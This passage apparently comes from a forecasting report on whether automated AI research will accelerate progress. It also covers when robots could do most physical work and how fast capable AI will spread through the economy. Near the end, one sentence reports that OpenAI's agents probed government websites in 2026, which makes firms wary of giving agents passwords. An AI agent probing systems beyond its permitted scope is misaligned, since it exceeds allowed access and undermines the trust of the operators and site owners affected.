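When Tadepalli drew the model's inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times, progress accelerated in 49% of the draws. He warns that this figure isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion. The model leaves out experiments, which could make acceleration harder, and AI that chooses research directions better than any person, which could make it easier.

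Cunningham and colleagues describe another way an acceleration could stall. Suppose two processes each use half the compute needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even making that process infinitely efficient would only double overall efficiency. Progress would speed up for a while and then stop until AI could improve the other process too. They expect such spurts because AI is better at work that is easy to check, such as making existing code run faster, than at designing new kinds of model.

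### Adding chips to the loop

AI could improve more than software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one field helps research in others and higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive in the model if these two kinds of feedback together overcome diminishing returns. In a simulation based on recent AI trends, automating all software research and 5% of research elsewhere leads to infinite growth within six years. Tasks that remain hard to automate don't change this result if automation advances quickly enough.

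The simulation shows that a little automation outside software could matter a lot. Its six years start only once software research is fully automated, and it doesn't show that this will happen. Chan and colleagues add that nobody has data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow progress.

*Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, from the research group Forethought, gives rough odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These figures are judgments, but their order is plausible given the high returns to past chip research. The hardware loops are much slower, however, because every round involves building or refitting factories.

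### The need for experiments

The main objection to a software explosion is that AI research depends on experiments, which need compute that extra researchers can't replace. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. If a company gained a million AI researchers but no additional chips, those researchers might just spend their time waiting for results.

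Researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model, by one estimate. As a rough guide, if companies divide their budgets sensibly, doubling the number of researchers without adding compute would raise total research input by only about 26%. The returns to research effort would then have to exceed 3, rather than 1, for progress to accelerate, and none of the central estimates for software is that high.

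A third is only a starting point, because the value of extra researchers could fall as they became abundant. Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied how AI companies responded to changes in the relative price of researchers and compute, to try to measure how easily one can replace the other. Depending on the assumptions, they found that researchers could replace compute quite easily, hardly at all, or somewhere in between.

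Supporters of the explosion hypothesis have several replies:

- **Experiments could get cheaper.** If better software halves the compute needed to train a model, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that quality. Chan and colleagues say that the limited data rule out a software explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they must.
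- **Small experiments could be enough.** Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones. But some methods work only at large scale, and a small experiment may miss them.
- **AI could choose experiments better.** In some situations, AI already predicts which research ideas will work more accurately than experts do. This gain has a limit, though. If one experiment in ten is now useful, perfect choices would be worth ten times as much compute and no more.

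Chan and colleagues also argue that AI progress would slow dramatically if companies had a tenth of their researchers, so having many more should speed it up. This argument is weaker than it looks, because other resources can limit how much extra researchers help. Losing nine of its ten cooks would ruin a restaurant, but a hundred cooks could not serve ten times as many meals from the same stove.

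The objection makes a purely software-driven explosion less likely than most published estimates of research returns imply, because those estimates attribute progress to growth in the number of researchers when it also depended on compute. It doesn't rule out such an explosion, since each reply to the objection could be partly right.

### What AI companies report

Leading AI companies report that AI already does a large share of their work. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. Anthropic also keeps an index of research automation. Its staff divided the company's model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the time people spend on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. The share of this work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% early in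 2026 to 26% in August.

Outsiders can't check the index, because Anthropic published only the totals and used its own models to make the ratings. The share of tasks also doesn't directly measure speed. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would be only about 35% faster.

The companies' productivity figures are also self-reported. Anthropic says its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and its staff reported roughly a fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. But in a METR trial of early-2025 tools, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Tools are far better now, but people may still misjudge their own speed as badly.

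OpenAI's evidence is also mixed. The company said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. But GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

Cunningham and colleagues have made the most direct attempt to use such reports to test whether the loop can sustain itself. They estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They also assume that each doubling of research effort doubles efficiency, which is close to Tadepalli's estimate. The loop therefore sustains itself only if a 4.5-point gain doubles research effort, which means each point must make AI research about 15% more productive.

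Their rough estimate of the actual effect since the launch of coding agents is 9% per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by only about half, so the loop isn't yet self-sustaining. But they think the effect has been growing, and they don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon. The estimate relies on engineers' reports of their own productivity, so the true figure could be well below 9%.

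A loop below the threshold can still amplify improvements from other sources. At 9% per point, each such improvement would lead to a second one about 60% as large, a third about 36% as large and so on, for a total of about 2.5 times the original.

Independent measures don't yet show a clear acceleration from automated research. The best score on the Epoch index has risen at a steady rate since late 2024, although AI went from writing almost none of Anthropic's code to writing most of it over the same period. The recent speed-up in METR's time horizons may have come from new training methods rather than from automated research. It may also be too early to see an effect, because most of the rise in Anthropic's index came within a few months of 2026.

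### What this means for the years after 2035

If the loop is weak, progress will depend mainly on human research effort and hardware, and neither can keep growing as it has. To keep increasing human research effort 2.4-fold a year, a company with 5,000 researchers would need more than 25 million within ten years. If total research input grew by only 10% a year in the 2040s and returns to research were close to 1, software efficiency would also grow by about 10% a year, compared with roughly 2.5-fold now. A loop that amplified this growth 2.5 times would raise it to about 25% a year.

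A strong loop would also eventually stop accelerating. If full automation came in 2032 and progress followed the first worked case, software would be about 1,000 times more efficient by 2038, compared with about 20 times in the second case. If software then approached its ceiling, further progress would depend on hardware again. The two cases might have similar rates of progress in 2045 but very different AI systems. A forecaster who thinks the loop could be strong should therefore allow for a large jump soon after automation rather than assume that explosive progress continues through the 2040s.

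The software loop could also fade, and better chips could then speed up progress later. Because the chip loop depends on factories, it would probably not have much effect until the late 2030s or the 2040s, even if AI could design excellent chips by 2032.

Faster AI research might not improve AI at everything. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at optimizing algorithms and other work that computers can check, from a broad one that includes most valuable work. After a narrow acceleration, AI in 2040 could be excellent at programming and mathematics but lack the data it needs to run a building site. A broad acceleration would not necessarily make the economy grow explosively.

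### The measurement that would decide it

To settle the question, researchers would need to measure how much faster software improves when AI research labor increases but compute for experiments does not. A company could give randomly chosen teams ten times as much AI labor and leave their other resources unchanged. In the model, these teams would improve software about four times as fast if λ were 0.6, and about 2.5 times as fast if it were 0.4. If experiments were the bottleneck, the teams would hardly speed up.

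Such a trial would measure only λ. To estimate β, the company would have to hold labor and compute constant for a year or two and see how quickly progress slowed as efficiency rose. The trial could also overstate λ, because teams that don't duplicate each other's work in an experiment might do so if the whole company expanded. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper alternative of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

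Even without an experiment, companies could publish how fast their software efficiency is improving and how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether acceleration occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs together. None of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

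The expected slowdown in the growth of computing power will also test whether AI can keep speeding up its own development. If software efficiency still improves faster each year for several years after the slowdown begins, forecasters should take a software explosion seriously. If AI does most of the research by then but efficiency grows no faster than it does today, they should expect people, experiments and hardware to limit the pace of progress through the 2040s.

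## When could robots do most physical work?

Much of the economy's work is physical, so people could still do a large part of it even if software advances very fast. Manufacturing employs about 13 million Americans, according to *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026), and builders, cooks, cleaners and farm workers also do mostly manual work. The AGI dates from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel don't cover this work, so robotics requires a separate forecast.

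AI's skill with text has not carried over to movement. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that it is fairly easy to make a computer match adults on an intelligence test, but very hard to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He argued that evolution refined seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without noticing the difficulty. AI systems can now solve research-level mathematics problems, but no robot has assembled a piece of IKEA furniture by itself, according to Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works*, a review of what robots can do.

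### What a working robot needs

A useful robot has to see its surroundings, handle objects without breaking them, keep working for a whole shift, and do all this safely and cheaply. Perception may be the easiest part to improve, because robots can use vision and language models built for other purposes. Hands are much harder to improve. Tesla has had trouble reproducing the human hand, according to Telegraf.news' *Заменят ли роботы-гуманоиды людей на заводах в 2026 году?*, a Russian-language article on humanoid robots.

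In the same article, Alberto Rodriguez of the robot maker Boston Dynamics calls reliability the biggest problem holding companies back. Most jobs have many steps, and any of them can fail. A robot that succeeds at each step 95% of the time will finish a ten-step job without a mistake 60% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will do so 99% of the time.

Safety concerns limit where humanoid robots can work, since one that loses its balance can fall on someone. Stanford University expects humanoids to work first in places with only objects and machines, then near trained workers, and last in homes and eldercare. Battery life is a smaller obstacle. Humanoids run for two to four hours under industrial loads, according to GII's *The Global Humanoid Robots Market 2026-2036*. Factories can swap batteries or rotate robots, so short battery life mostly adds to the cost.

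Robot prices vary widely with what the robot can do. Epoch AI lists a small Unitree humanoid at $13,500 and one from the American company Figure at $130,000. In the World Economic Forum's *'The hardest advances in robotics are behind us'* (2026), the MIT roboticist Daniela Rus says a robot able to wash dishes or fold clothes might cost half a million dollars. The parts for a Chinese-made humanoid cost about $35,000 in 2025, and Bank of America expects this to fall below $17,000 by 2030, according to Fortune (2026).

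Cheap hardware would not be enough to make robots cheap to use if people had to supervise them. A $35,000 robot that worked 20 hours a day for five years would cost about $1 an hour, before repairs, electricity and software. If it worked at a quarter of human speed, replacing an hour of human work would cost about $4. If one person paid $25 an hour supervised five such robots, that would add $5 to each robot-hour, or $20 to each hour of human work replaced. Supervision would then cost five times as much as the robot itself.

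### How robots learn

Most industrial robots follow a script. A welding arm makes the same movement thousands of times and can't adapt if someone moves the part. The best results on harder tasks come from robot foundation models, which developers train on broad data before adapting them to a particular job.

Developers commonly start with a model that has already learned from images and text, so it can recognize a towel and understand an instruction to fold it. They then train it on recordings that pair camera images with motor commands, until it can predict the next movement. Finally, they fine-tune it on the specific task. Physical Intelligence, an American company, needed less than nine hours of extra data for most of its attempts at the "Robot Olympics", a set of everyday challenges such as opening a lock with a key.

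Broad training seems to help. Epoch AI describes tests in which the Toyota Research Institute compared a fine-tuned general model with models trained for single tasks, using 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones. The general model did at least as well on nearly all tasks.

Recordings of movement are scarce, though. The roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, discusses three ways to get more of them without having useful robots first:

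- **Teleoperation.** A person steers a robot through a task again and again while a computer records every joint and camera. The data is accurate but slow to collect.
- **Simulation.** Virtual robots can learn to walk, fly or do backflips. Simulated handling is much less reliable because it depends on friction and tiny deformations that are hard to model, and an error of less than a millimeter can mean a dropped glass.
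- **Video.** The internet has plenty of footage of people cooking and folding laundry, but software can't yet recover exact finger movements from a flat image.

Some companies record people instead of robots. China's Spirit AI has about 1,000 contract workers who wear motion recorders while opening refrigerators and preparing food, according to Novinata.bg's *„Мозъкът“ на роботите е на прага на голям технологичен скок*. Robots can also improve by reinforcement learning, but this is slow on real hardware because someone may have to put everything back after each attempt.

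### The data gap

Goldberg calculated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything a leading vision-language model is trained on. The largest robot dataset reported when he wrote held about one year of recordings and had taken just under a year to collect. At that rate, collecting as much data for robots would take about 100,000 years. All of YouTube, at about 35,000 years of video, would not fill the gap.

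Goldberg doesn't expect general-purpose robots to take that long, and data collection has already sped up. The data company Scale AI gathered more than 100,000 hours of robot data, or about 11 years' worth, in one year, according to IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*. If the amount collected doubled every year, the total would pass 100,000 years in about twelve years. With 120,000 working robots each recording for 20 hours a day, collecting that much would take one year.

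Nobody will buy 120,000 robots that can't yet do anything useful, so Goldberg proposes starting with narrow jobs and combining learned models with traditional engineering. The robots could then do paid work while they collect data. Goldberg has a commercial interest in this approach because he co-founded Ambi Robotics, which has gathered 22 years of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. Its machines still drop a package a few times an hour, and people help out. Sorting packages is much more repetitive than housework, so a general-purpose robot would probably learn less from 22 years of it than from 22 years of varied chores.

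The Robot Report describes a disagreement among roboticists over whether to rely on more data or on engineering. Those who favor data argue that robots may need far less of it than language models did, provided it is varied enough. Their best evidence comes from Physical Intelligence, which trained a model on data from about 104 homes and had it tidy bedrooms in homes it had not seen. The model did almost as well as one trained on the test homes, although it often failed on the first try. Data from about a hundred homes may therefore be enough for a robot to cope with an unfamiliar bedroom, though not to tidy it reliably.

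Robots could become more reliable steadily and predictably with more data, but still too slowly. Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded about 52% of the time on its Robot Olympics tasks. Reaching 99.9% would require cutting failures almost 500-fold, or halving them about nine times. If doubling the data halved the failures, this would take about 500 times as much data, which a large fleet could collect. If each halving took ten times as much data, robots would need nearly a billion times as much. Only the faster rate of improvement would bring reliable general-purpose robots by the 2030s.

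Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the robot vacuum maker iRobot, writes that today's humanoids will not learn real dexterity however much money companies spend on training them (quoted in 24 Chasa's *Учени*, a Bulgarian version of an Associated Press report). He thinks companies are collecting the wrong data, because people handle things largely by touch, which video doesn't record. The results so far support a weaker claim. Physical Intelligence's robot can turn a key in a lock, which the creator of the Robot Olympics considers extremely hard without force sensing, but there is no evidence that it can do so with an unfamiliar lock. Even if Brooks is right about today's humanoids, better touch sensors might solve the problem by 2040.

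### The best results of 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI reviewed the evidence for 14 tasks and judged that robots were in full commercial use for only two: picking varied items in warehouses and navigating underwater. The warehouse result is among the strongest it found for handling objects.

| Task and robot | Setting | Success rate | Speed | Human help or limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking warehouse items, Amazon's Vulcan | Working warehouses | Over 99%, from interviews | Close to human | Calls a person for rare items |
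| Folding napkins, DYNA Robotics | One 24-hour run | 99.4% | About 60% of human | None during the run |
| Plugging connectors into battery packs, CATL | Factory | 99%, claimed | Human | Not reported |
| Sorting packages, Figure | One-hour demonstration | 95%, claimed | A quarter of human | Recovered from errors by itself |
| Folding T-shirts and shorts, Physical Intelligence | Demonstrations, some in a new home | 95%, or 75% for harder items such as jeans | A fifth of human or less | Shirts must already be buttoned |
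| Lacing shoes, ByteDance | Laboratory | 83% | A fifth of human | No test on other shoes |
| Assembling a simple shelf, UC Berkeley | Laboratory | None given | None given | A person does all the screwing |

Most of these figures come from the companies and describe their best demonstrations. DYNA's robot folded just over 850 napkins in 24 hours, or about one every 100 seconds, so the claim that it reached 60% of human speed seems generous. CATL's 99% figure may apply to only one kind of connector. Spirit AI, which has robots on CATL's production lines, reports success rates of up to 90% on some simple, well-structured tasks.

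Robots' success depends heavily on how controlled the setting is. Amazon's Vulcan works in an area without people, among storage pods designed for it. No robot has cleaned a whole kitchen, including loading the dishwasher, putting things away and wiping the surfaces. Different robots have done each of these tasks, but Epoch AI found almost no tests with a nearly full dishwasher or dried-on food. It calls robots' inability to cope with new objects and places the main bottleneck, a bigger one than speed.

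Robots could therefore take over different kinds of physical work at very different times. Mining companies already run thousands of driverless trucks at remote sites. Construction has acute labor shortages and would benefit greatly from robots, but building sites change every day, which makes the work harder to automate. People disagree about how much more factories could gain. Some argue that ordinary machines already do most of the repetitive work, so more dexterous robots would add little. Others argue that general-purpose robots would let small firms automate jobs that could never justify the cost of a custom production line.

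### The record of self-driving cars

Driving is the best precedent because engineers have worked on it for decades and the results are measurable. Five driverless vehicles gave a convincing demonstration in 2005 by finishing a 132-mile desert race. In 2009, Google started the project that became Waymo, which opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in 2020, 15 years after the race. About four years later, in the last quarter of 2024, driverless cars provided 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

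In the same article, the median expert expected driverless cars to provide 7.3% of these trips in 2027. Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster, expected 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030, which means the share would roughly double every year. He thinks the experts paid too little attention to regulation and to the work of expanding city by city. If his trend continued, nearly all ride-hailing trips would be driverless by about 2033, almost 30 years after the desert race. It would probably take longer, because most technologies spread more slowly as they near full adoption.

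Brooks argues that making something work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers. He describes a Waymo ride that left him at the wrong place despite more than 20 minutes talking to customer support. Waymo's cars still rely on remote operators in unfamiliar situations.

A household robot that followed the same path as self-driving cars, starting from demonstrations in 2025, would go on sale around 2040 and still be rare in the mid-2040s. It could be faster, because mistakes in chores like folding shirts aren't deadly and developers now start with much better models. But driving tolerates larger position errors, since a car can be ten centimeters off and still be in its lane, while a hand that misses a glass by that much can't pick it up. The Norwegian company 1X already rents out a household humanoid for about $500 a month, although Epoch AI thinks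 the robot's demonstration of watering plants was not autonomous.

The first forecasts for driving were also too early, at least as forecasts of when the technology would be widely used. In a survey of 352 AI researchers, described in the World Economic Forum's *This is when robots will start beating humans at every task* (2017), the expected date for machines to take over truck driving was 2027, but people still drive nearly all trucks.

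### How long it would take to build enough robots

Even perfect robots would have to be made in huge numbers to do most physical work. Companies shipped about 13,000 humanoids in 2025, according to *The Future of Humanoid Robots* by Robots in Life, a website that compiles market research. That count is uncertain, since a November 2026 report estimated that there were only about 10,000 worldwide.

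A billion is a reasonable estimate of how many robots it would take for machines to do most physical work. Working at human speed for 20 hours a day, they would do as much work as 2.5 billion people working eight-hour days. At a quarter of human speed, they would replace only about 600 million people. If each robot lasted ten years, keeping a billion in use would require making 100 million a year, slightly more than the world's current annual production of motor vehicles.

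Raising output from 13,000 humanoids a year to 100 million would require about a 7,700-fold increase, or 12.9 doublings. Bank of America expects 90,000 humanoids in 2026, and starting from there would require 10.1 doublings.

| Starting point | Doublings needed | Date if output doubles every year | Date if output doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 in 2025 | 12.9 | 2038 | 2051 |
| 90,000 in 2026 | 10.1 | 2036 | 2046 |

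If output doubles every year until it reaches 100 million robots, the total ever made would then be about 200 million. At a steady 100 million a year, reaching a billion would take another eight or nine years. That would be in the mid-2040s on the faster schedule and around 2055 to 2060 on the slower one.

Doubling every year for more than a decade would be exceptional. The consultancy Deloitte expects the world's stock of industrial robots to grow from about 5 million in 2025 to 5.5 million in 2026. At that rate, the stock would double about every seven years. But industrial robots are mature products, and a general-purpose robot would have many more buyers.

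Most published forecasts come from people with a financial interest in robots. *MetaTrend Robotics* (2024) quotes the technology investor Vinod Khosla as saying there could be a billion two-legged robots by 2040. For that to happen, annual output would have to slightly more than double every year from 2025, reaching nearly 500 million robots in 2040, about five times the number of vehicles the car industry makes each year. Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing a humanoid, has predicted a price of $20,000.

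Forecasts also differ among banks, which can earn fees when robot companies raise money. Bank of America forecasts 1.2 million humanoid shipments in 2030 and 3 billion humanoids by 2060. Morgan Stanley doesn't expect annual sales, apparently in the United States alone, to pass 1 million until after 2036, but values the market at over $5 trillion by 2050. RoboticsTomorrow's *Humanoid Robots* (2025), written by market researchers, forecast just over 40,000 shipments in 2032, half of Bank of America's figure for 2026. Forecasts of the market's value in 2035 range from $9 billion to $251 billion, according to Robots in Life. At $25,000 per robot, that would be 360,000 to 10 million robots.

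Some people in the industry are more cautious than their interests would suggest. In Caixin Global's *Bringing humanoid robots to market* (2026), the founder of the Chinese company Robot Era says that humanoids need another five to ten years to become commercially viable. In McKinsey's *The age of thinking machines*, a consultant expects most growth to come between 2035 and 2040. If the rapid doublings don't begin until 2035, the dates in the table would be most of a decade later.

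The number of humanoid robots is also an imperfect measure of automation, because a lot of physical work could be automated with few of them. Other machines are better suited to many tasks, and Amazon alone has deployed over a million warehouse robots, most with limited autonomy.

### Robots that build robots

Production could grow much faster if robots made robots. More robots could then build more factories, which would make still more robots. Some researchers call this an industrial explosion. It resembles the feedback loop in AI research, except that each round needs metal, energy and buildings.

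How fast the number of robots grows depends on how much work each new one takes:

*growth rate = (share of robots making robots ÷ robot-years of work per new robot) − share wearing out each year*

Suppose building a robot takes two robot-years of work, including its share of the work of building mines, factories and power plants, and each robot lasts ten years. If all robots help build more, the stock grows by 40% a year and doubles in about two years. If half of them do other work, it grows by 15% a year and doubles in about five years. If building a robot takes four robot-years and half the robots still do other work, the stock grows by only 2.5% a year and doubles in 28 years. Two robot-years is a plausible order of magnitude, since $35,000 of parts costs as much as two years of human labor at $17,500 a year, but nobody has measured the figure for an economy run by robots.

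One published estimate is surprisingly slow. JawaPos' *Robot Humanoid Diprediksi Lampaui Jumlah Manusia pada 2083* reports an analysis by researchers at the University of Milan, the University of Exeter and Rockefeller University. In it, humanoid robots would outnumber people by about 2083 if robots can make more robots and have enough electricity and parts. Otherwise, there would be only about 4 billion humanoids in 2100. The analysis starts from market projections of more than 1 billion by 2050, so even on the faster path, the number of humanoids would double only about every ten years. That path is just one of more than 4,000 combinations of assumptions that the researchers tried.

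Materials are the most immediate objection. China supplies 74% of the rare-earth metals used in strong motor magnets, according to Robots in Life, and making a humanoid's parts outside China costs 3.7 times as much. Actuators, which move the joints, account for 40–50% of the cost of parts. They need precision screws and bearings that GII says are difficult to mass-produce. Robots could help build more mines and bearing factories, but someone would still have to find the ore and get permission to mine it.

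Energy would become a limit later. If each robot used half a kilowatt for 20 hours a day, a billion of them would need about 12% of the electricity the world now generates. Ten billion would need more than all of it. Neither materials nor energy rules out rapid growth, but the slowest part of the supply chain would limit its speed. If power plants took five years to build, the number of robots could not keep doubling every two years for long.

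An industrial explosion can't begin until robots can do nearly all the work involved. If people still had to install the wiring in each new factory, the number of electricians would limit how many factories could open. Robots can't yet connect cables inside a computer case, so they are probably at least several years away from doing nearly all of this work, and quite possibly decades.

### Milestones that would move the dates

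The most informative test would put the same robot in a hundred unfamiliar homes or small workplaces for a month, without retraining, and count how often it needed help. Epoch AI estimates that a robot that could do laundry and cleaning with more than 90% reliability would find a large market even at around $20,000. If a robot rarely needed help in such a test by 2030, forecasters should consider widespread use in the late 2030s quite likely. If robots in 2035 still needed retraining for small changes, such as different pans, the 2050s or later would be a better guess.

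Companies could also publish how failure rates change as their robots collect data. If failure rates halved each time the amount of varied data doubled, that would largely answer Goldberg's objection. If they leveled off and fell again only after developers added touch sensors, Brooks would have been right that touch sensing was missing.

Driverless taxis' share of American ride-hailing trips in 2027 will provide evidence sooner. If it reaches 7%, local rules and construction are less of an obstacle than Mayland believes, and robots in other public places could spread faster too. A share near 2% would fit his forecast of steady doubling, and a share below 1% would be a reason to forecast later dates for robots that work among the public.

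Growth in manufacturing depends mainly on whether sales keep doubling once research laboratories and curious early buyers have their robots. The 2036–2038 dates for mass production would be credible if more than a million humanoids shipped in 2030, mostly to firms ordering again. An early sign of an industrial explosion would be a steady fall in the hours of human work needed to make each robot, including the work of suppliers and of the people who build the factories.

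## How fast will capable AI spread through the economy?

Software that can run a company's accounts, or a robot that can wire a building, has no economic effect until someone uses it. A long-range forecast of AI's economic effects therefore has to include the time adoption takes. If AI that can do most professional work arrives in 2035 and firms need five years to make full use of it, its main effects would come around 2040. If they need 40 years, as they did with electricity, the effects would come around 2075.

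### From invention to reorganized work

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor divide the spread of AI into four stages. First, researchers invent a method, such as large language models. Companies then build products on it, such as a code editor with built-in AI. Next, people start using the products, and early adopters include those who use AI to make simple apps for themselves. Finally, organizations rebuild their work around the products.

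The law review site Jotwell illustrates the first three stages with a new language model, a legal research tool built on it, and the effort to persuade law firms to use the tool. The fourth stage, in which firms change how they work, is harder. A firm that still bills by the hour loses money when the tool cuts the work on a contract from five hours to ten minutes. To profit from the tool, the firm may have to charge fixed fees, hire fewer junior lawyers and find another way to train senior ones, and a better model doesn't make any of these changes much easier.

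Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption and reorganization determine how quickly AI affects the economy. The technology publisher O'Reilly summarizes their view as saying that AI will change the economy only as fast as economic, social and infrastructure conditions allow. They still expect large effects, comparing AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed work over decades. If they are right, a breakthrough that came two years early would bring its effects forward by about two years but would not make them more sudden.

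### How long earlier technologies took

An adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated an average lag of 45 years for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the work to 31 technologies and found an average of 41 years.

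| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag |
|---|---|---|
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
| Electric vehicles | 1973 | 37 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

Average adoption lags are a poor guide to how fast AI will spread in rich countries, because they include many poor countries that got new technologies decades later. Newer technologies have mostly arrived much faster, but the shortest lags overstate the change. For example, Fink and colleagues measured 4G by how many people lived within reach of a network, whether or not they used it, and operators could often add 4G to masts they already had.

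The lag also depends on what counts as the invention. People in most countries could use generative AI within a year or two of ChatGPT's launch in 2022, so counting from that launch gives a lag about as short as 4G's. Counting from the first AI programs of the 1950s gives a lag of about 70 years.

A technology can reach every country and still be used little in some of them. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they get new technologies, but falling further behind in how much they use them. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use the average technology about half as intensively as advanced economies do.

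The electrification of American factories is the best-known example of slow reorganization. The economist Paul David described how a central steam engine used to drive every machine in a factory through shafts and belts. Owners at first gained little from electricity because they replaced the engine with a large electric motor and changed nothing else. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. Electric motors supplied about 5% of factories' mechanical power around 1900 and a little over half by 1920. According to 24 Chasa, David found that electrification raised factory productivity noticeably only in the 1920s, about four decades after it began.

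Reorganization can also make productivity look worse before it looks better. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this the productivity J-curve. Suppose a company of 100 people makes 100 units a week, then assigns ten of them to rebuild its procedures around AI. If output falls to 90, measured productivity drops by 10%. The ten are creating something valuable, but national statistics mostly don't count new procedures or training as output. If the company makes 120 units once the ten return to their old jobs, measured productivity rises by a third, although part of that gain is the return on the earlier investment.

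Brynjolfsson and his colleagues estimated that American total factor productivity in 2017 would be almost 16% above its official level if the statistics counted the hidden investment that accompanied computers and software.

The J-curve makes weak productivity figures hard to interpret. Small gains in the first years of AI could mean that firms are still reorganizing, which would fit the J-curve, or that AI isn't very useful to them. Anyone who cites the J-curve should say when they expect the gains to appear, because otherwise no result could count against it.

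### AI as a remote employee

AI might be able to redesign the office that uses it, which an electric motor could not do for a factory. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that AI would become a "drop-in remote worker", which joins a company much as a new remote employee does. Companies already give remote employees an account, a manager and some work, and they could do the same with AI without rebuilding anything.

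Capable AI could also help speed up its own adoption by doing the office work involved, such as connecting old databases, writing down procedures and preparing documents for regulators. AI Frontiers notes that steam and electricity could not do this, and that investors tend to pay for whatever earns a return.

AI could spread through the economy even if some companies were slow to change, because new firms run mostly by AI could undercut them. If such firms started with 1% of a market and the ratio of their share to everyone else's doubled each year, they would have half the market in under seven years.

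Aschenbrenner thought AI could spread through the economy abruptly, because weaker models take so much work to install that many firms may still be setting them up when a model arrives that needs hardly any setup.

This argument is most convincing for work that companies already send to outside contractors, such as translation, bookkeeping and some programming. The customer judges the result and may not care who produced it. In other work, a remote AI worker would face obstacles that better technology might not remove.

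Licensing is the most rigid of these. Where the law requires a human doctor, a new AI-run clinic has to hire one, just as an old hospital does. AI Frontiers also lists medical-device rules, insurance reimbursement and the European Union's requirements for "high-risk" AI. One doctor could approve the work of many AI systems, but the time she must spend on each case would limit their output. If each case took her six minutes, she could approve only ten an hour.

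In early October 2026, 27.6% of American health care and social assistance businesses used AI, compared with 24.6% of all businesses, according to official data republished by the consultancy Kent Applied in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. This counts against the idea that regulation keeps AI out of whole industries. But these businesses may be using AI only for tasks that generally need no license, such as drafting letters or summarizing notes, and not for treating patients.

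Liability and trust both depend on a track record. AI Frontiers points out that American law hasn't settled who pays when an algorithm misses a tumor. Insurers usually price a risk from past claims, and a model released a few months ago has hardly any. Firms also have reason to be careful about giving passwords to AI agents after OpenAI's agents probed government websites in 2026. These problems matter less where mistakes do little harm, and developers could solve some of them by accepting liability themselves. But a good record takes years to build when mistakes can kill, and this is one reason driverless taxis have expanded city by city.

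Tacit knowledge is what people know about their work but haven't written down, such as which customer always pays late. A human employee picks it up over several months. Most current models can't do this, because they stop learning when training ends, but AI that kept learning on the job could.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view therefore fits current AI better, while Aschenbrenner's could fit the AI of the late 2030s. By then many firms will have the accounts, contracts and digital records that AI needs, so switching to a better model could be more like upgrading from 3G to 4G than like electrifying a factory. But firms that let AI take over whole jobs would still have to make decisions about responsibility and staff that an AI assistant doesn't require. For such AI, a lag of 5 to 20 years seems more plausible than the 40 years that electrification took, and a lag near 5 years is more likely for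 unlicensed office work.

### How many firms use AI now

The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of American firms every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. The share that said yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied. The earlier figures match the range of 17% to 20% that the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports for December to early May.

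The U.S. Census Bureau has changed its question about businesses' AI use twice. Until November 2025, it asked only about AI used in producing goods or services. TechInformed (2026) reports that reported AI use almost doubled when the bureau began asking about any business function. In October 2026, the bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" because of an executive order (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*).

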